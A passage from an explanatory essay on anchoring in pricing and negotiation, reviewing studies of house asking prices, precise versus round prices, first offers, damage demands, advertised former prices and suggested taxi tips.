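The effect is so much smaller than in Tucson partly because buyers of real houses can take weeks to decide, see many other houses, and walk away. A high asking price may also put off bidders who would have competed with one another, so the final price could barely change even if every remaining buyer was strongly anchored. Sales records also leave out overpriced houses that never sold. The result is therefore better evidence of how much sellers gain by overpricing than of how buyers think.

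Bucchianeri and Minson found that asking prices had a stronger effect in areas where more owners had fallen behind on their mortgages or lost their homes. Recent sales may be a poor guide to value in these areas, in which case buyers would be right to give the asking price more weight.

### Exact prices and round ones

Sellers can also ask for $351,432 instead of $350,000. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted less from an exact number than from a round one. In one of them, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Pricing and the brain*, people estimated what a shop had paid for a television. Each was told that it sold for $4,988, $5,000 or $5,012. Those who saw $5,000 gave much lower estimates than either other group, so the difference can't be explained by how high the price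 was.

Janiszewski and Uy think people adjust from a starting number in steps, and that an exact number makes the steps smaller. Someone who doubts a toaster is worth $20 may consider $19 or $18, whereas someone who sees $19.95 may consider $19.75. The same number of steps therefore leaves the second person closer to the starting number. FORRT's entry for their paper, *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, lists a successful replication of one of the studies in 2023, although an interaction between exactness and motivation did not replicate.

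Buyers also have a good reason to adjust less from an exact price, since the seller may have worked it out carefully. Exactness would then be a sign that T, the mean squared error of the asking price in the formula for the best share, is small. A buyer whose own typical error is $8,000 should give a weight of 31% to an asking price with a typical error of $12,000, and 39% to one with a typical error of $10,000.

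*The Numbers Game*, by Mateen, Qian and colleagues, used about 77 million American listings from 2000 to 2022 to test whether sellers who set exact asking prices know more about the market. The results suggest that they do, at least a little. Short-term investors, who probably knew the market, were about 12 percentage points less likely than other sellers to choose a round price. Round prices were also less common where more recent sales nearby gave sellers more information. Houses with round asking prices drew more aggressive counteroffers and sold for roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percent less than those with exact ones.

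But informed sellers may be better at selling, in which case an uninformed seller would gain little by copying their precise prices. Experiments can separate the effect of a precise price from the seller's skill. *The Price Precision Effect* (2010), by Thomas, Simon and Kadiyali, found that homeowners would pay more for a house priced at $364,578 than at $365,000, although no seller had set either price. In sales records, each extra zero at the end of the asking price was associated with a sale price 0.17% lower on Long Island and 0.09% lower in South Florida.

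Leib and colleagues found that an exact asking price can also hurt the seller. They asked 1,809 people to make offers for imaginary flats. Among people who had read that buyers usually offer less than the asking price, offers averaged about $209,000 when the price was round and $217,000 when it was exact. Among those who had read that buyers usually offer more, round prices led to higher offers, about $257,000 compared with $252,000. In the Amsterdam records, where most buyers did pay more than the asking price, each step towards a rounder price went with a 0.6% higher sale price. We would not expect this reversal if exact prices sold for more in Florida only because better houses had them. Both the idea of smaller steps and the idea that exact prices deserve more weight predict it, since in each case people stay closer to an exact number whether they offer more or less than it.

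### A signal that anyone can copy

A seller who asks 10 percent too much risks waiting months for a sale, but changing $350,000 to $351,432 carries little risk. If buyers reward exact prices, sellers who know nothing about the market can use them too, and once enough of them do, an exact price no longer suggests that the seller knows the market. This has not happened yet in the listings that Mateen and colleagues studied, where only about a quarter of sellers used exact prices. One reason may be that exact prices make some buyers less willing to start negotiating.

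Experienced buyers may also discount an asking price that is too precise. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which 223 German estate agents and 230 amateurs considered a house priced at around €980,000. The roundest price was exactly €980,000, and the most precise was €978,781.63 or €981,218.37. Amateurs were willing to pay about €30,000 more for each extra digit of precision. Agents were willing to pay more up to four or five digits, as in €978,800 or €978,790, and less after that.

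The agents seem to have concluded that a seller who prices a house to the cent doesn't know how houses are sold. Ratings of the seller's competence accounted for the results in both groups, whereas the exactness of people's own counteroffers, a rough measure of step size, did not. In further experiments, very exact prices stopped backfiring with experts when the seller gave a plausible reason for them. This makes sense because a reason, such as a list of comparable sales, gives buyers something to check beyond the price itself.

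The general strength of the exactness effect is less clear. Loschelder and colleagues write that all 49 studies published by March 2016 had found stronger anchoring with more exact numbers. Even if the effect is real and every study had an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that all 49 would succeed is about 1 in 56,000, so researchers have probably left failed studies unpublished. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which followed a plan fixed in advance, exactness had little or no effect.

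In the metastudy, experimenters supplied the numbers, and participants may have had no reason to think that an exact number came from someone better informed. Exactness could matter more when a seller has chosen the price, but a buyer who ignores it loses little accuracy. In the example where the exact price is typically off by $10,000 and the round one by $12,000, giving both the same 31% weight raises the buyer's typical error by only about $90.

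## First offers: numbers named by an opponent

An opening offer is usually weaker evidence of what something is worth than an asking price, because someone bargaining face to face can name an extreme price and give it up a minute later, while a seller who asks too much for a house may wait months for a buyer. In experiments, more ambitious opening offers still lead to better prices for the people who make them, although it is much less certain that making the first offer is an advantage in itself.

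### The range between two limits

Each side in a negotiation has a limit beyond which it would do better to walk away. *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, calls this limit the reservation price and distinguishes it from the target, the price a negotiator hopes for.

Suppose the owner of a used car already has an offer of $8,000 and won't sell for less. A buyer could get an equally good car elsewhere for $12,000 and won't pay more. Any price between $8,000 and $12,000 is better for both of them than no deal. But neither knows the other's limit, and the owner wants the highest price possible while the buyer wants the lowest.

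The seller plans to ask for $13,000 and the buyer plans to offer $7,000, and they will then meet halfway. If neither influences the other, they agree on $10,000 whoever speaks first. Now suppose that whoever speaks second moves their planned number 30% of the way towards the first offer. If the seller opens, the buyer offers $8,800 and they agree on $10,900. If the buyer opens, the seller asks for $11,200 and they agree on $9,100. The order of speaking changes the price by $1,800, although neither side's limit changes.

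If a seller opens at $15,000 and the buyer counters with $9,400, the halfway point is $12,200. That is more than the buyer will pay, so the seller must go below it or lose the sale.

The price can also rise without any anchoring. If the buyer ignores the $15,000 and offers $7,000 as planned, the halfway point is $11,000 rather than $10,000. A higher price after a higher opening offer therefore doesn't prove that the offer changed anyone's judgment, and counteroffers are better evidence of whether it did.

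### Who opens, and what the other side thinks about

Galinsky and Mussweiler's *First offers as anchors* (2001) reported three experiments in which pairs of people negotiated a price. In one, they bargained over the sale of a factory. The experimenters told some people to make the first offer and others to wait for one, according to Outlook Business' *Focusing on the small things*. In all three experiments, whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better price. According to Oesch and Galinsky's *First offers in negotiations*, first offers explained more than half of the variation in the prices that experienced managers agreed on.

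The advantage of making the first offer disappeared when the person receiving it focused on the opponent's alternatives to a deal (in the first experiment), the opponent's limit (in the second), or their own target (in the third). But the advantage remained when people thought about their own alternatives or the opponent's target.

Galinsky and Mussweiler explain the effect of a first offer by selective accessibility, the idea that a number brings to mind facts that fit it. A buyer who hears $13,000 can counteract the effect by thinking about the $8,000 someone else has offered the seller, or about the price the buyer had hoped for, because both bring lower figures to mind. Thinking about the buyer's own alternative, a similar car for $12,000, does not counteract it.

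These instructions might also help a buyer who wasn't anchored at all. Thinking about the seller's alternatives is a good way to estimate the seller's limit, and thinking about their own target probably encourages buyers to ask for more. Oesch and Galinsky report that negotiators who focus on their targets make more extreme first offers than those who focus on their limits. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the instructions help than evidence of why they help.

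### What 90 studies found

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is the largest summary of this research. It follows a preregistered plan and combines 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The table gives average effects as Hedges' g, where a positive number means a better result for the person who made the first offer.

| Outcome | Average effect | Number of effects |
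|---|---|---|
| Agreed price, for people who moved first rather than second | 0.42 | 80 |
| Agreed price, after an ambitious rather than a moderate first offer | 1.14 | 187 |
| Chance of reaching a deal, after an ambitious offer | −0.42 | 13 |
| How the other side felt about the negotiation and the relationship | −0.40 | 41 |

An effect of 0.42 means that a randomly chosen first mover would do better than a randomly chosen second mover about 62% of the time, if results follow a bell curve. But journals seem to have published too many studies that found an advantage in moving first. Correcting for this reduces the average effect to between −0.13 and 0.32, depending on the method. One of the methods Petrowsky and colleagues consider best suited to such varied results gives −0.03. The general advice to speak first therefore has little support.

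The evidence for ambitious offers is stronger. Some methods find no publication bias in these results, and others lower the average effect to 0.56 or 0.32. The size of the effect depends on how far apart the two opening offers are. If one is 10% higher than the other, the expected effect is about 0.45.

Another 53 effects measure the correlation between first offers and final prices when negotiators choose their own offers. The average is 0.62, so first offers account for about 38% of the variation in prices. Some of this correlation is probably not causal, since a seller with good alternatives is likely both to open higher and to hold out for more.

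Average prices also exclude negotiations that failed. The car's owner gains $2,000 over the $8,000 alternative by selling at $10,000, and $3,000 by selling at $11,000. A more ambitious opening offer that raises the price from $10,000 to $11,000 is worth making only if it reduces the chance of a deal by less than a third. If the chance was 90%, for example, it must stay above 60%. Only seven studies measured how often ambitious offers led to an impasse, and all seven involved bargaining over a single issue.

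Using a first offer as an anchor can reduce the total profit of people who bargain repeatedly. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach, 2014) reports experiments in which negotiators who did this made more profit per deal, but their opponents were less willing to deal with them again. In a market with many possible partners, they made less profit overall because more of their negotiations failed or took a long time. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis could not detect such losses, because 357 of the 374 effects came from one-time interactions.

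### Four prices for a factory

Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, 1,052 people acted as buyers of a pharmaceutical plant, in a case Galinsky and Mussweiler used in 2001. The buyers knew they could pay at most $25 million. A simulated seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million, turned down any lower counteroffer and asked for a better one, allowing up to four counteroffers in total.

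Buyers who faced higher opening offers made higher first and final counteroffers. They also thought a deal and a good relationship with the seller were less likely. In the second experiment, 1,069 people negotiated several issues in the sale of a café. The results were similar, but the effect on counteroffers was smaller.

Part of the effect on counteroffers needs no psychological explanation, because a buyer has no reason to offer more than the seller asks. A buyer might offer $22 million if the seller asks for $26 million, but not if the seller asks for $21 million. This limit on counteroffers cannot explain the differences among the three higher prices, which were all above the most the buyer could pay. The seller moved first in every condition, so the experiments support making ambitious offers but do not test whether it is better to go first.

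Buyers who received higher offers were angrier, and anger best predicted how likely they thought the negotiation was to fail. They also reported thinking less about the plant's advantages, which is the opposite of what selective accessibility predicts. People may not be able to report such thoughts accurately, and the buyers answered these questions only after bargaining. But as Petrowsky and colleagues point out, poor self-knowledge should hide the effect rather than reverse it.

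### When moving first is a disadvantage

Some experienced negotiators advise never making the first offer, and several recent experiments support them. In 2014 and 2016, Loschelder and others found that first movers can lose by revealing what they want. Suppose a job candidate and a recruiter both prefer the same city for the job. If the candidate asks for that city first, the recruiter can pretend to dislike the idea and demand a lower salary in return. The Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move* describes an experiment in which this disadvantage was smaller when the other person was cooperative. People tended to benefit from moving first when their offer covered only the issues the two sides disagreed on.

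First movers can also ask for too little. If the buyer of the used car was about to offer $11,000, a seller who opens at $10,000 has lost at least $1,000. According to Columbia Business School, Galinsky advises negotiators to know the item's market value, and what it is worth to the other side and to themselves, before they go first. Experience may not prevent the problem. De Haan and Linde (2022), in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, cite a 2008 experiment by Cotter and Henley in which experienced bargainers did worse when they moved first.

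Petrowsky and colleagues conclude that first movers lose in some complex negotiations but not on average, though their figures are less conclusive. In negotiations where the sides had some shared preferences or could trade one issue for another, the average effect of moving first was 0.28 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.67), before any correction for publication bias. They also estimate that about 80% of the true effects of moving first lie between −0.32 and 1.16. A negotiator who knows little about the other side, or who may be about to reveal a shared preference, should therefore give the average little weight.

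### Evidence or pull?

A buyer may be right to raise an offer after hearing a high price. Suppose half of all sellers will accept no less than $8,000 and the other half no less than $10,000. Sellers with the $10,000 limit always open at $13,000. Those with the $8,000 limit open at $13,000 half the time and at $11,000 otherwise. When a buyer hears $13,000, the chance that the seller's limit is $10,000 rises from one half to two thirds. The seller's expected limit rises from $9,000 to $9,333, so a somewhat higher counteroffer is sensible.

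If every seller opens at $13,000, a buyer can't learn from the offer how low a particular seller would go. A buyer who raises a counteroffer anyway has been influenced by the number itself. In ordinary negotiations, this looks the same as raising a counteroffer because the opening offer was informative.

De Haan and Linde separated them by varying what the person who chose the number knew. At Maastricht University, 462 people bargained in groups of three. A producer offered a good at a price, and a retailer accepted or rejected the offer. The retailer knew what the good would sell for in the shop and shared any profit with a silent partner, so both wanted a low price. Everyone knew the rules and could earn real money.

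Before naming a price, most producers had to say whether it would be higher or lower than a given number. This number came from a random draw, the silent partner, or the retailer. Only some of the silent partners knew the shop price. A partner who didn't know it couldn't reveal anything about it, but still wanted to mislead the producer. If producers distrust numbers from uninformed partners, they should respond to them less than to random ones. If they look for information in the numbers, they should respond more to those from informed people.

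| Who chose the number | Wanted a low price | Knew the shop price | Rise in the producer's price per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | No | No | 0.22 |
| Uninformed partner | Yes | No | 0.43 |
| Informed partner | Yes | Yes | 0.33 |
| Retailer | Yes | Yes | 0.31 |

Producers moved towards all four kinds of number, and the differences between the kinds were small enough to be due to chance. De Haan and Linde conclude that the numbers worked as anchors and that producers neither resisted an opponent's number nor looked for information in it. An opponent's number probably contained little information, because the numbers chosen by informed people had no clear relationship with the shop price.

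With only about 30 producers for each kind of number, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.2, which would be large compared with the effects themselves. The experiment is good evidence that an opponent's number can influence judgments, but weaker evidence that people trust it as much as a random one. The random number's effect is also surprising because, in the Amsterdam experiment, rolling a die before pricing wine hardly affected the prices people gave. Perhaps the 30 or so producers were more easily influenced because they had to guess what a stranger would accept, which is harder than deciding what a bottle of wine is worth to oneself.

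Retailers and their partners gained nothing from choosing the number. Producers asked for 772 points on average after seeing a retailer's number and 749 when they saw no number. By the estimate in the table, a retailer who named 300 instead of 700 would have lowered the price by about 120 points. De Haan and Linde suggest that the retailers did not realise how much they could gain by naming a low number.

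### Demands in court

Larger demands for damages usually lead to larger awards, even though the claimant has an obvious interest in asking for more. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), combined 93 effects from 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. The numbers shown to participants included claimants' demands, prosecutors' recommended sentences and legal caps on damages. On average, the judgments of people who saw a number differed by 0.58 standard deviations from those of people who saw none, and judgments made after high and low numbers differed by 0.91. There were signs of publication bias. In some of the sentencing experiments, people moved towards a prosecutor's demand even though they knew it was random.

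A demand may reasonably affect an award if it tells jurors how badly the claimant was hurt. But Bystranowski and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Chapman and Bornstein in which larger demands raised awards without changing people's views of the injury. Jurors might still have taken the demand as a guide to what courts usually award, since the claimant's lawyer knows this and most jurors don't, but they should expect the lawyer's figure to be too high. Studies disagree about whether an absurd demand damages the claimant's credibility enough to reduce the award. In several, awards kept rising with the demand, which gives lawyers little reason to ask for less.

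### Defences

Negotiators can defend themselves by choosing their own number before the other side names one. The advice experiments suggest that people who have already written down an estimate may move less towards someone else's. A target is more useful to write down than a limit. The buyers of the pharmaceutical plant knew their limit, but the seller's opening offer still affected their counteroffers. A buyer with a $12,000 limit for the used car would refuse to pay $12,500, but could still pay $11,500 when the seller would have taken $9,000. In Galinsky and Mussweiler's third experiment, the first mover's advantage disappeared when the other side thought about their own target.

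Another defence is to list reasons why the opponent's number is wrong. Psychologists call this considering the opposite, and Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that it reduces anchoring. Negotiators can do a version of this by thinking about the opponent's limit or alternatives. The method gives people a definite task, unlike a general warning about anchoring, which did not help in replications. It was originally thought to counter selective accessibility, in which an anchor brings to mind mainly facts that fit it, but the evidence for that theory has weakened. The method could still work simply because a buyer who lists a car's faults has more facts to set against the price.

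Considering the opposite can also make a buyer undervalue a fairly priced car and lose it to someone else. Listing only reasons the price is too high is most useful when the buyer has good reason to think it is exaggerated. When the price might be fair, the buyer should also list reasons it could be too low.

Negotiating teams may need to guard against anchoring as much as individuals do. *The anchoring-bias in groups* reports three studies in which cooperative groups were susceptible to anchoring. The effect was weaker in groups that had to explain how they reached their decision and in groups whose members were motivated to compete.

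A counteroffer gives the other side a number to consider too. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Orr and Guthrie, 2005), an earlier meta-analysis of simulated negotiations, found a correlation of about 0.5 between opening numbers and outcomes. Bystranowski and colleagues note that the effect was smaller when negotiators had other numbers to consider, but that the difference was not statistically significant. In court, a defendant's figure seems to have less influence than a claimant's, and researchers disagree about how much it helps the defendant.

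Hearing the first offer may affect the counteroffer, so it is best to prepare the counteroffer beforehand. In the used car example, a buyer who still offers the planned $7,000 after hearing $13,000 pays $10,000 instead of $10,900. But if the seller opens at $15,000, the buyer would have to offer $5,000 to keep the halfway point at $10,000. A counteroffer that low may cause the same anger as an extreme first offer and end the negotiation.

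Being able to walk away protects people from deals worse than their best alternative, but not from a poor price that still beats it. In the 2001 experiments, thinking about one's own alternatives did not remove the first mover's advantage. Having more alternatives can even make things worse. Schaerer, Loschelder and Swaab found in *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations* that negotiators with several alternatives made lower demands than those with only one, and underestimated both their own limit and their opponent's. A seller with offers of $8,000, $6,000 and $5,000 for a car should therefore think only about the $8,000 offer.

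A buyer who walks away too early can miss a good deal. Suppose a seller opens at $13,000 for a car, and the buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere for $12,000. The opening demand is above the buyer's limit, but the seller may well accept much less. If they would have settled on $10,900, a buyer who leaves in anger and buys the other car loses $1,100.

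## Advertised former prices: what they do to buyers

A shop can give shoppers a number to start from by printing "was $200, now $100" on a jacket's tag. The $200 is a reference price, which is a shown or remembered price that buyers use to judge the asking price. Higher reference prices raise sales, even when no customer has ever paid them.

### Why an old price matters

A former price can suggest quality. If other people bought a jacket for $200, some of them presumably looked at it closely and thought it was worth that much. A shopper who knows little about jackets can rely on their judgment.

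It can also make the purchase feel like a gain. The economist Richard Thaler proposed that buyers care about how good a deal they are getting as well as about the product, and called the value of the deal "transaction utility". Huang (2018), in *Transaction Utility and Consumer Choice*, writes a buyer's total benefit as

(V − P) + α(O − P),

where V is what the product is worth to the buyer, P is the price and O is the original price. The number α is the amount of money the buyer would give up for one more dollar of discount. The buyer makes the purchase if the total is at least zero, so their willingness to pay is

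(V + αO) / (1 + α).

Suppose a jacket is worth $90 to a shopper, its tag reads "was $160", and α is 0.4. The shopper will pay up to $110. At that price they lose $20 on the jacket itself, but the $50 discount feels worth $20.

Each extra dollar on the former price raises this shopper's willingness to pay by 29 cents. An experimenter who showed different former prices to different groups would therefore measure an anchoring index of 0.29, even though nobody had misjudged the jacket's value.

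Both responses are reasonable if the shop really charged the former price. Earlier buyers did pay it, and a shopper who enjoys a bargain has found one. If the price will soon go back up, the shopper also has a good reason to buy now. If the shop invented the former price, nobody paid it and the shopper has saved nothing.

A shop can easily invent a "was" price because, unlike someone selling a house, it never has to find anyone who will pay that price. Raising the figure takes only a new label, though the shop risks a fine or a bad reputation.

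### An informed buyer and a misled one

In *Discount Pricing* (2017), Armstrong and Chen model a seller whose customers arrive in two groups. Early buyers can judge the product's quality, but late buyers can't and didn't see the first price, so they rely on what the seller tells them about that price.

Here is one of their examples, scaled up to a jacket with 100 potential buyers. For a jacket of quality q, the 50 early buyers will each pay up to q dollars, and the 50 late buyers will each pay up to half that. Designing the jacket costs the seller q²/4 dollars, and each copy is then free to make.

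If the seller has to report the first price truthfully, late buyers can work out the jacket's quality, q, from it, because the early buyers would not have overpaid. A better jacket then brings in more money from both groups, with the seller earning 50q from the early buyers and 25q from the late ones. Profit is highest when q is 150.

If the seller can say anything and the late buyers know it, they ignore the tag. Improving the jacket then brings in more money only from the early buyers, so the best q falls to 100. The late buyers can work this out, so they pay $50.

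If the late buyers believe the tag, the seller makes the same $100 jacket, claims it used to sell for $200, and charges them $100. A claim above $200 would not be credible, because a jacket that good would cost more to design than the early buyers would pay for it.

| | Truthful tags | False tags, informed late buyers | False tags, misled late buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True first price | $150 | $100 | $100 |
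| First price claimed | $150 | Any (ignored) | $200 |
| Price to late buyers | $75 | $50 | $100 |
| Value to late buyers | $75 | $50 | $50 |
| Seller's profit | $5,625 | $5,000 | $7,500 |

Misled buyers pay the original price for a jacket they believe is half off, and each loses $50. Informed buyers avoid the loss but learn nothing from the tag, so a seller who would have made a better jacket can't prove to them that it is better. A legal ban on false tags would increase this seller's earnings and reduce those of a seller with gullible customers.

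A second version of the model concerns clearance sales. A jacket that did not sell is probably not very good, but failing to sell at a high price is a weaker sign of poor quality. If the jacket's quality is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200, one that failed to sell at $150 has an average quality of $75, compared with $50 for one that failed to sell at $100. Truthful tags can do some harm here by encouraging the seller to start with a higher price to impress later shoppers. The jacket then more often goes to somebody who values it less.

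### Whether people believe exaggerated prices

Advertised former prices seem to partly mislead real shoppers. Blair and Landon (1981) found that reference prices in advertisements raised people's estimates of how much they would save, but by less than the advertisements claimed.

Partly doubting advertised savings does little to protect shoppers when shops can exaggerate without penalty. If shoppers believe half of any claimed saving, a shop can claim $100 to convince them they are saving $50. They will believe an honest shop's real $50 discount is only $25.

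Experiments suggest that even a very implausible reference price can influence buyers, though there must be a point at which a claim becomes too absurd to work. In the second of two experiments in *Consumer evaluation of reference price advertisements*, people saw implausible or highly implausible reference prices. The size of the reference price still affected how they judged the offer, but information about other brands' prices no longer did.

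Urbany, Bearden and Weilbaker (1988), in *The effect of plausible and exaggerated reference prices on consumer perceptions*, found that a higher "regular" price also made people see less benefit in checking other shops. This makes the error harder to correct, since other shops' prices are the best check on the claim. Armstrong and Chen quote a suggestion from the 1988 paper that people believe exaggerated prices partly because they think such prices are illegal and the law is strictly enforced.

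In a survey reported in YouGov's *Deceptive deals or real savings?*, 51% of consumers said that brands regularly offer fake discounts. But distrusting discounts in general doesn't help a shopper work out whether a particular jacket used to cost $200, $120 or $100.

In a British experiment for Citizens Advice's *Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability*, more than 8,000 adults shopped on imitation websites for broadband, gym memberships and hotels, and each correct choice entered them into a lottery. Those who saw "was" and "now" prices were less likely to pick the best-value offer and less likely to visit a competitor's site. They also tended to overspend. Without these prices, self-described bargain-hunters and people who knew more about finance chose better than others, but they lost some of that advantage when they saw them.

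Citizens Advice concludes that reference prices, genuine or not, can harm people. But in the experiment, shoppers could in principle find the best offer from the details on the screen, so a former price could only distract them. A former price might be more useful to someone choosing between two jackets whose quality they can't judge.

### Choices with real money

Much of the research on reference prices measures opinions and intentions. *Strengthening the Influence of Advertised Reference Prices* (Kan and colleagues, 2013) lists effects on what people consider a fair price, a normal price and the lowest price available elsewhere, though it also cites a study of actual sales. People may be more careful when they have to pay. Among the studies Li and colleagues reviewed, price anchors had weaker effects in those that used real money, though other differences between the studies may explain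 this.

Huang found a strong effect even in experiments with real money. In one, 358 students decided whether to buy an imaginary product that was worth $9 to them. If they bought it at $7, for example, they earned $2. They also saw an "original price", which did not affect their earnings. Students were more likely to buy when the original price was above the selling price, and less likely when it was below. This remained true in a version that displayed what they would earn.

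In another experiment, students with a $5 coupon chose between two products. One product always earned them more money, while the other let them use more of the coupon. They chose the less profitable product 30% of the time. Some of these choices may have been careless, but Huang estimates that students gave up 37 to 57 cents to gain a dollar of apparent discount.

Huang had told the students what the product was worth, so the original price could not have changed their view of its value. Beliefs about quality and anchored estimates of value therefore don't explain the result, and the feeling of getting a good deal probably matters on its own. Whether giving up money for that feeling is a mistake depends on how much people enjoy it. Armstrong and Chen are reluctant to count such pleasure as a benefit when the seller produced it by lying.

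### List prices that nobody paid

The best field evidence comes from the outlet stores of a large American fashion chain, which Ngwe studied in *Essays on Price Discrimination*. The stores sell some goods that the chain first sold at full price elsewhere, so their original prices are genuine. They also sell "factory" goods made only for outlets, with original prices that no customer has ever paid. On average, the factory goods had a list price of about $309 and sold for $123.

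Ngwe estimated how list prices affect sales when the selling price and visible features, such as colour and material, stay the same. A list price $50 higher raised a product's sales by about 10%. An extra dollar on the list price increased sales by as much as taking 18 cents off the selling price.

In a further estimate, the extra dollar was worth about 26 cents when the original price was genuine and 23 cents when the chain had invented it. Most shoppers apparently couldn't tell genuine prices from invented ones, or didn't care.

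These figures could be too high if products with higher list prices were better in ways the data don't record. Ngwe tried to correct for this using the list prices of other kinds of products in the same collections. The estimated effect rose from 15 cents to 18, though one would expect the correction to reduce it, so some differences in quality may still affect the estimate.

Experience did not protect customers much. If list prices work only by suggesting quality, people who know the brand should pay less attention to them. But repeat customers were slightly more responsive than new ones, with an extra dollar on the list price worth about 12 cents to them and 8 cents to new customers. This may be because people who love discounts are more likely to come back. Repeat customers might also use list prices sensibly, to rank products. Someone who has learned that the chain's factory goods sell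 for about 40% of the list price will expect to pay $140 for a bag marked $350, and may reasonably think it is better than one marked $300.

But that wouldn't explain why a discount attracted more buyers when it was larger than most others in the store that week. This pattern fits the idea that people enjoy a good deal and judge how good a discount is by comparing it with the others around it.

The ranking also misleads shoppers who use it to compare factory goods with the chain's regular products. Consumers' Checkbook (2026), an American non-profit, visited outlets of 40 brands and found that more than half of the goods were made specifically for the outlets, often from thinner or cheaper materials.

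Sellers can mislead buyers even with a true list price. The University of Florida's *Score a discount on Amazon?* (2022) describes a study of more than 1,700 vacuum cleaners sold on Amazon in 2016 and 2017. In 28% of the cases where a list price was added beside the selling price, the selling price went up at the same time. In those cases it rose by 23% on average, then fell again days later when the list price was removed. A vacuum cleaner might cost $100 on Monday and $123 on Tuesday, when a true list price of $150 appears beside it.

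These products improved their sales rank by 15% despite the higher prices. The rank compares each product with everything else in the home and kitchen category, so a busy shopping season alone would not explain the improvement. A sudden rise in demand for particular models could.

### J.C. Penney

In February 2012, the American department store chain J.C. Penney replaced most of its coupons and sales with lower everyday prices. According to Huang, it reported a net loss of $163 million in the first quarter under the new system. Its annual sales fell by about 25%, from $17.3 billion in 2011 to $13.0 billion in 2012. In April 2013 the company dismissed Ron Johnson, the chief executive behind the change, and went back to discounts.

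People often tell this story as proof that customers prefer a fake bargain to an honest price, and it does fit the other evidence. A $40 shirt with no former price may look like a cheap shirt, while the same shirt marked down from $80 looks like a good one. Penney's competitors were also still advertising large discounts.

Coupons can also raise revenue without fooling anyone. Suppose 50 customers will pay $60 for a pair of shoes and another 50 will pay only $40 but don't mind collecting coupons. A shop that charges $60 and offers a $20 coupon takes in $5,000 if only the second group uses it. With a single price, it can take in at most $4,000, which is 20% less. This can't be the whole explanation, because Penney also lost shoppers. Unlike everyday prices, a sale that ends on Sunday gives people a reason to come this week.

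Johnson made other changes at the same time. Penney brought in new brands, started dividing its stores into small branded shops, and replaced its advertising. Some regular customers may have disliked these changes more than the prices. A weak economy is a less likely cause, since sales at Penney's rival Macy's grew that year.

Sales fell again in 2013, to $11.9 billion, despite the return of discounts. Customers who had left may have formed new habits, or the pricing may not have been the main problem. The case shows that a chain can't safely remove discounts while its competitors keep theirs, but it is poor evidence of how much former prices alone affect buyers.

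### Suggested tips

Payment screens in New York taxis suggest tips, but riders can enter their own amount. In *Default Tips*, Haggag and Paci (2014) used data from more than 13 million rides to test whether the suggestions affect what riders tip. One company's screens suggested $2, $3 or $4 for fares under $15 and 20, 25 or 30 percent for higher fares, so the lowest suggestion jumped from $2 to $3 at $15 (Hoover 2020, *Asking for Too Much?*). Riders with fares just below and just above $15 should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference in their tips must come from the screen.

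Haggag and Paci found that higher suggested tips on taxi screens increased tips considerably, but also that more riders left no tip on their card. They supported the result by comparing taxis with different companies' screens. Hoover objects that the screens also differed in layout, and instead uses a change one company made in February 2011, when it raised its suggestions from 15, 20 and 25 percent to 20, 25 and 30 percent. Tips in taxis with its screens rose by about $0.57 per ride relative to taxis with the other company's screens.

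Donkor (2021), in *The Economic Value of Norm Conformity and Menu-Opt-Out Costs*, found that the average tip in taxis with the changed screens rose from 17.45% to 18.84% of the fare. Suggested tips had gone up by 5 percentage points and actual tips by 1.39, which would be an anchoring index of 0.28. Unlike Haggag and Paci, Donkor found no change in the share of riders who left no tip, but the share who used the suggestions fell from 58% to 47%.

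Anchoring is probably not the main reason for the increase. Pressing a button is easier than working out 15% of $11.85 at the end of a taxi ride. Donkor estimates that riders act as if entering their own tip costs them $0.92 on average. When the fare is a multiple of $10 and the arithmetic is easy, the estimate falls to about 5 cents, and riders are less likely to use the suggestions. Anchoring wouldn't easily explain that difference, because an anchor of 20% should influence people about as much on a $20 fare as on a $19 one.

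Riders may also take the suggestions as information about what other people tip. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Being prompted to tip more can influence you* (2022) reports later results from Hoover that support both explanations. Late-night riders, who are more likely to be tired or drunk, were 33% more likely to accept a suggested tip. After the suggested tips went up, passengers travelling to or from tourist destinations were 35% more likely to tip above the average manually entered amount. Residents, who should already know what is normal, increased their tips less.

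The screen may mislead tourists who rely on it. Donkor estimates that the normal tip is about 21% of the fare. Before the change, the middle suggestion was close to this, at 20%. A visitor who took the new middle suggestion of 25% as normal would overpay by about 50 cents on an average fare. Anchoring might explain some of the residents' increase, but so could effort.

### An expensive option beside the target

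Sellers can also make a product look more attractive by putting a more expensive one next to it. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a $170 camera and a $240 one, and they split evenly. When another group could also choose a $470 camera, 57% picked the $240 one and 22% the $170 one. Among people in that group who didn't choose the $470 camera, 72% picked the $240 one, compared with 50% in the first group.

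The $470 price may have worked as an anchor and raised what people were willing to pay for a camera. But comparison between the options could also explain the result. The $240 camera is the more expensive of the original two, but when the $470 camera is added, it is less than a quarter of the way up the range from $170 to $470. In *Reference price and price perceptions*, Niedrich, Sharma and Wedell (2001) found that people judge a price by comparing it with particular prices in the category and with the range they cover, rather than with a single typical price. Choosing the middle option can also be sensible for someone who knows little about cameras, if shops stock what sells and most people have ordinary needs.

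If the number alone caused the effect, any high number should work, even one that isn't the price of a camera. Crompton and Jeong, in *Experiments Testing the Effectiveness of Purposeful Anchoring on Reference Price*, tested how several kinds of numbers affected what students thought public leisure services should cost. Expensive decoys and relevant numbers influenced the students in only some conditions, and numbers unrelated to the service had no effect. This makes comparison a better explanation than anchoring, although the mixed results suggest that sellers can't rely on an expensive option. Nobody in the camera experiment had to buy a camera, so the effect on real purchases may be smaller.

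### When exploitation works

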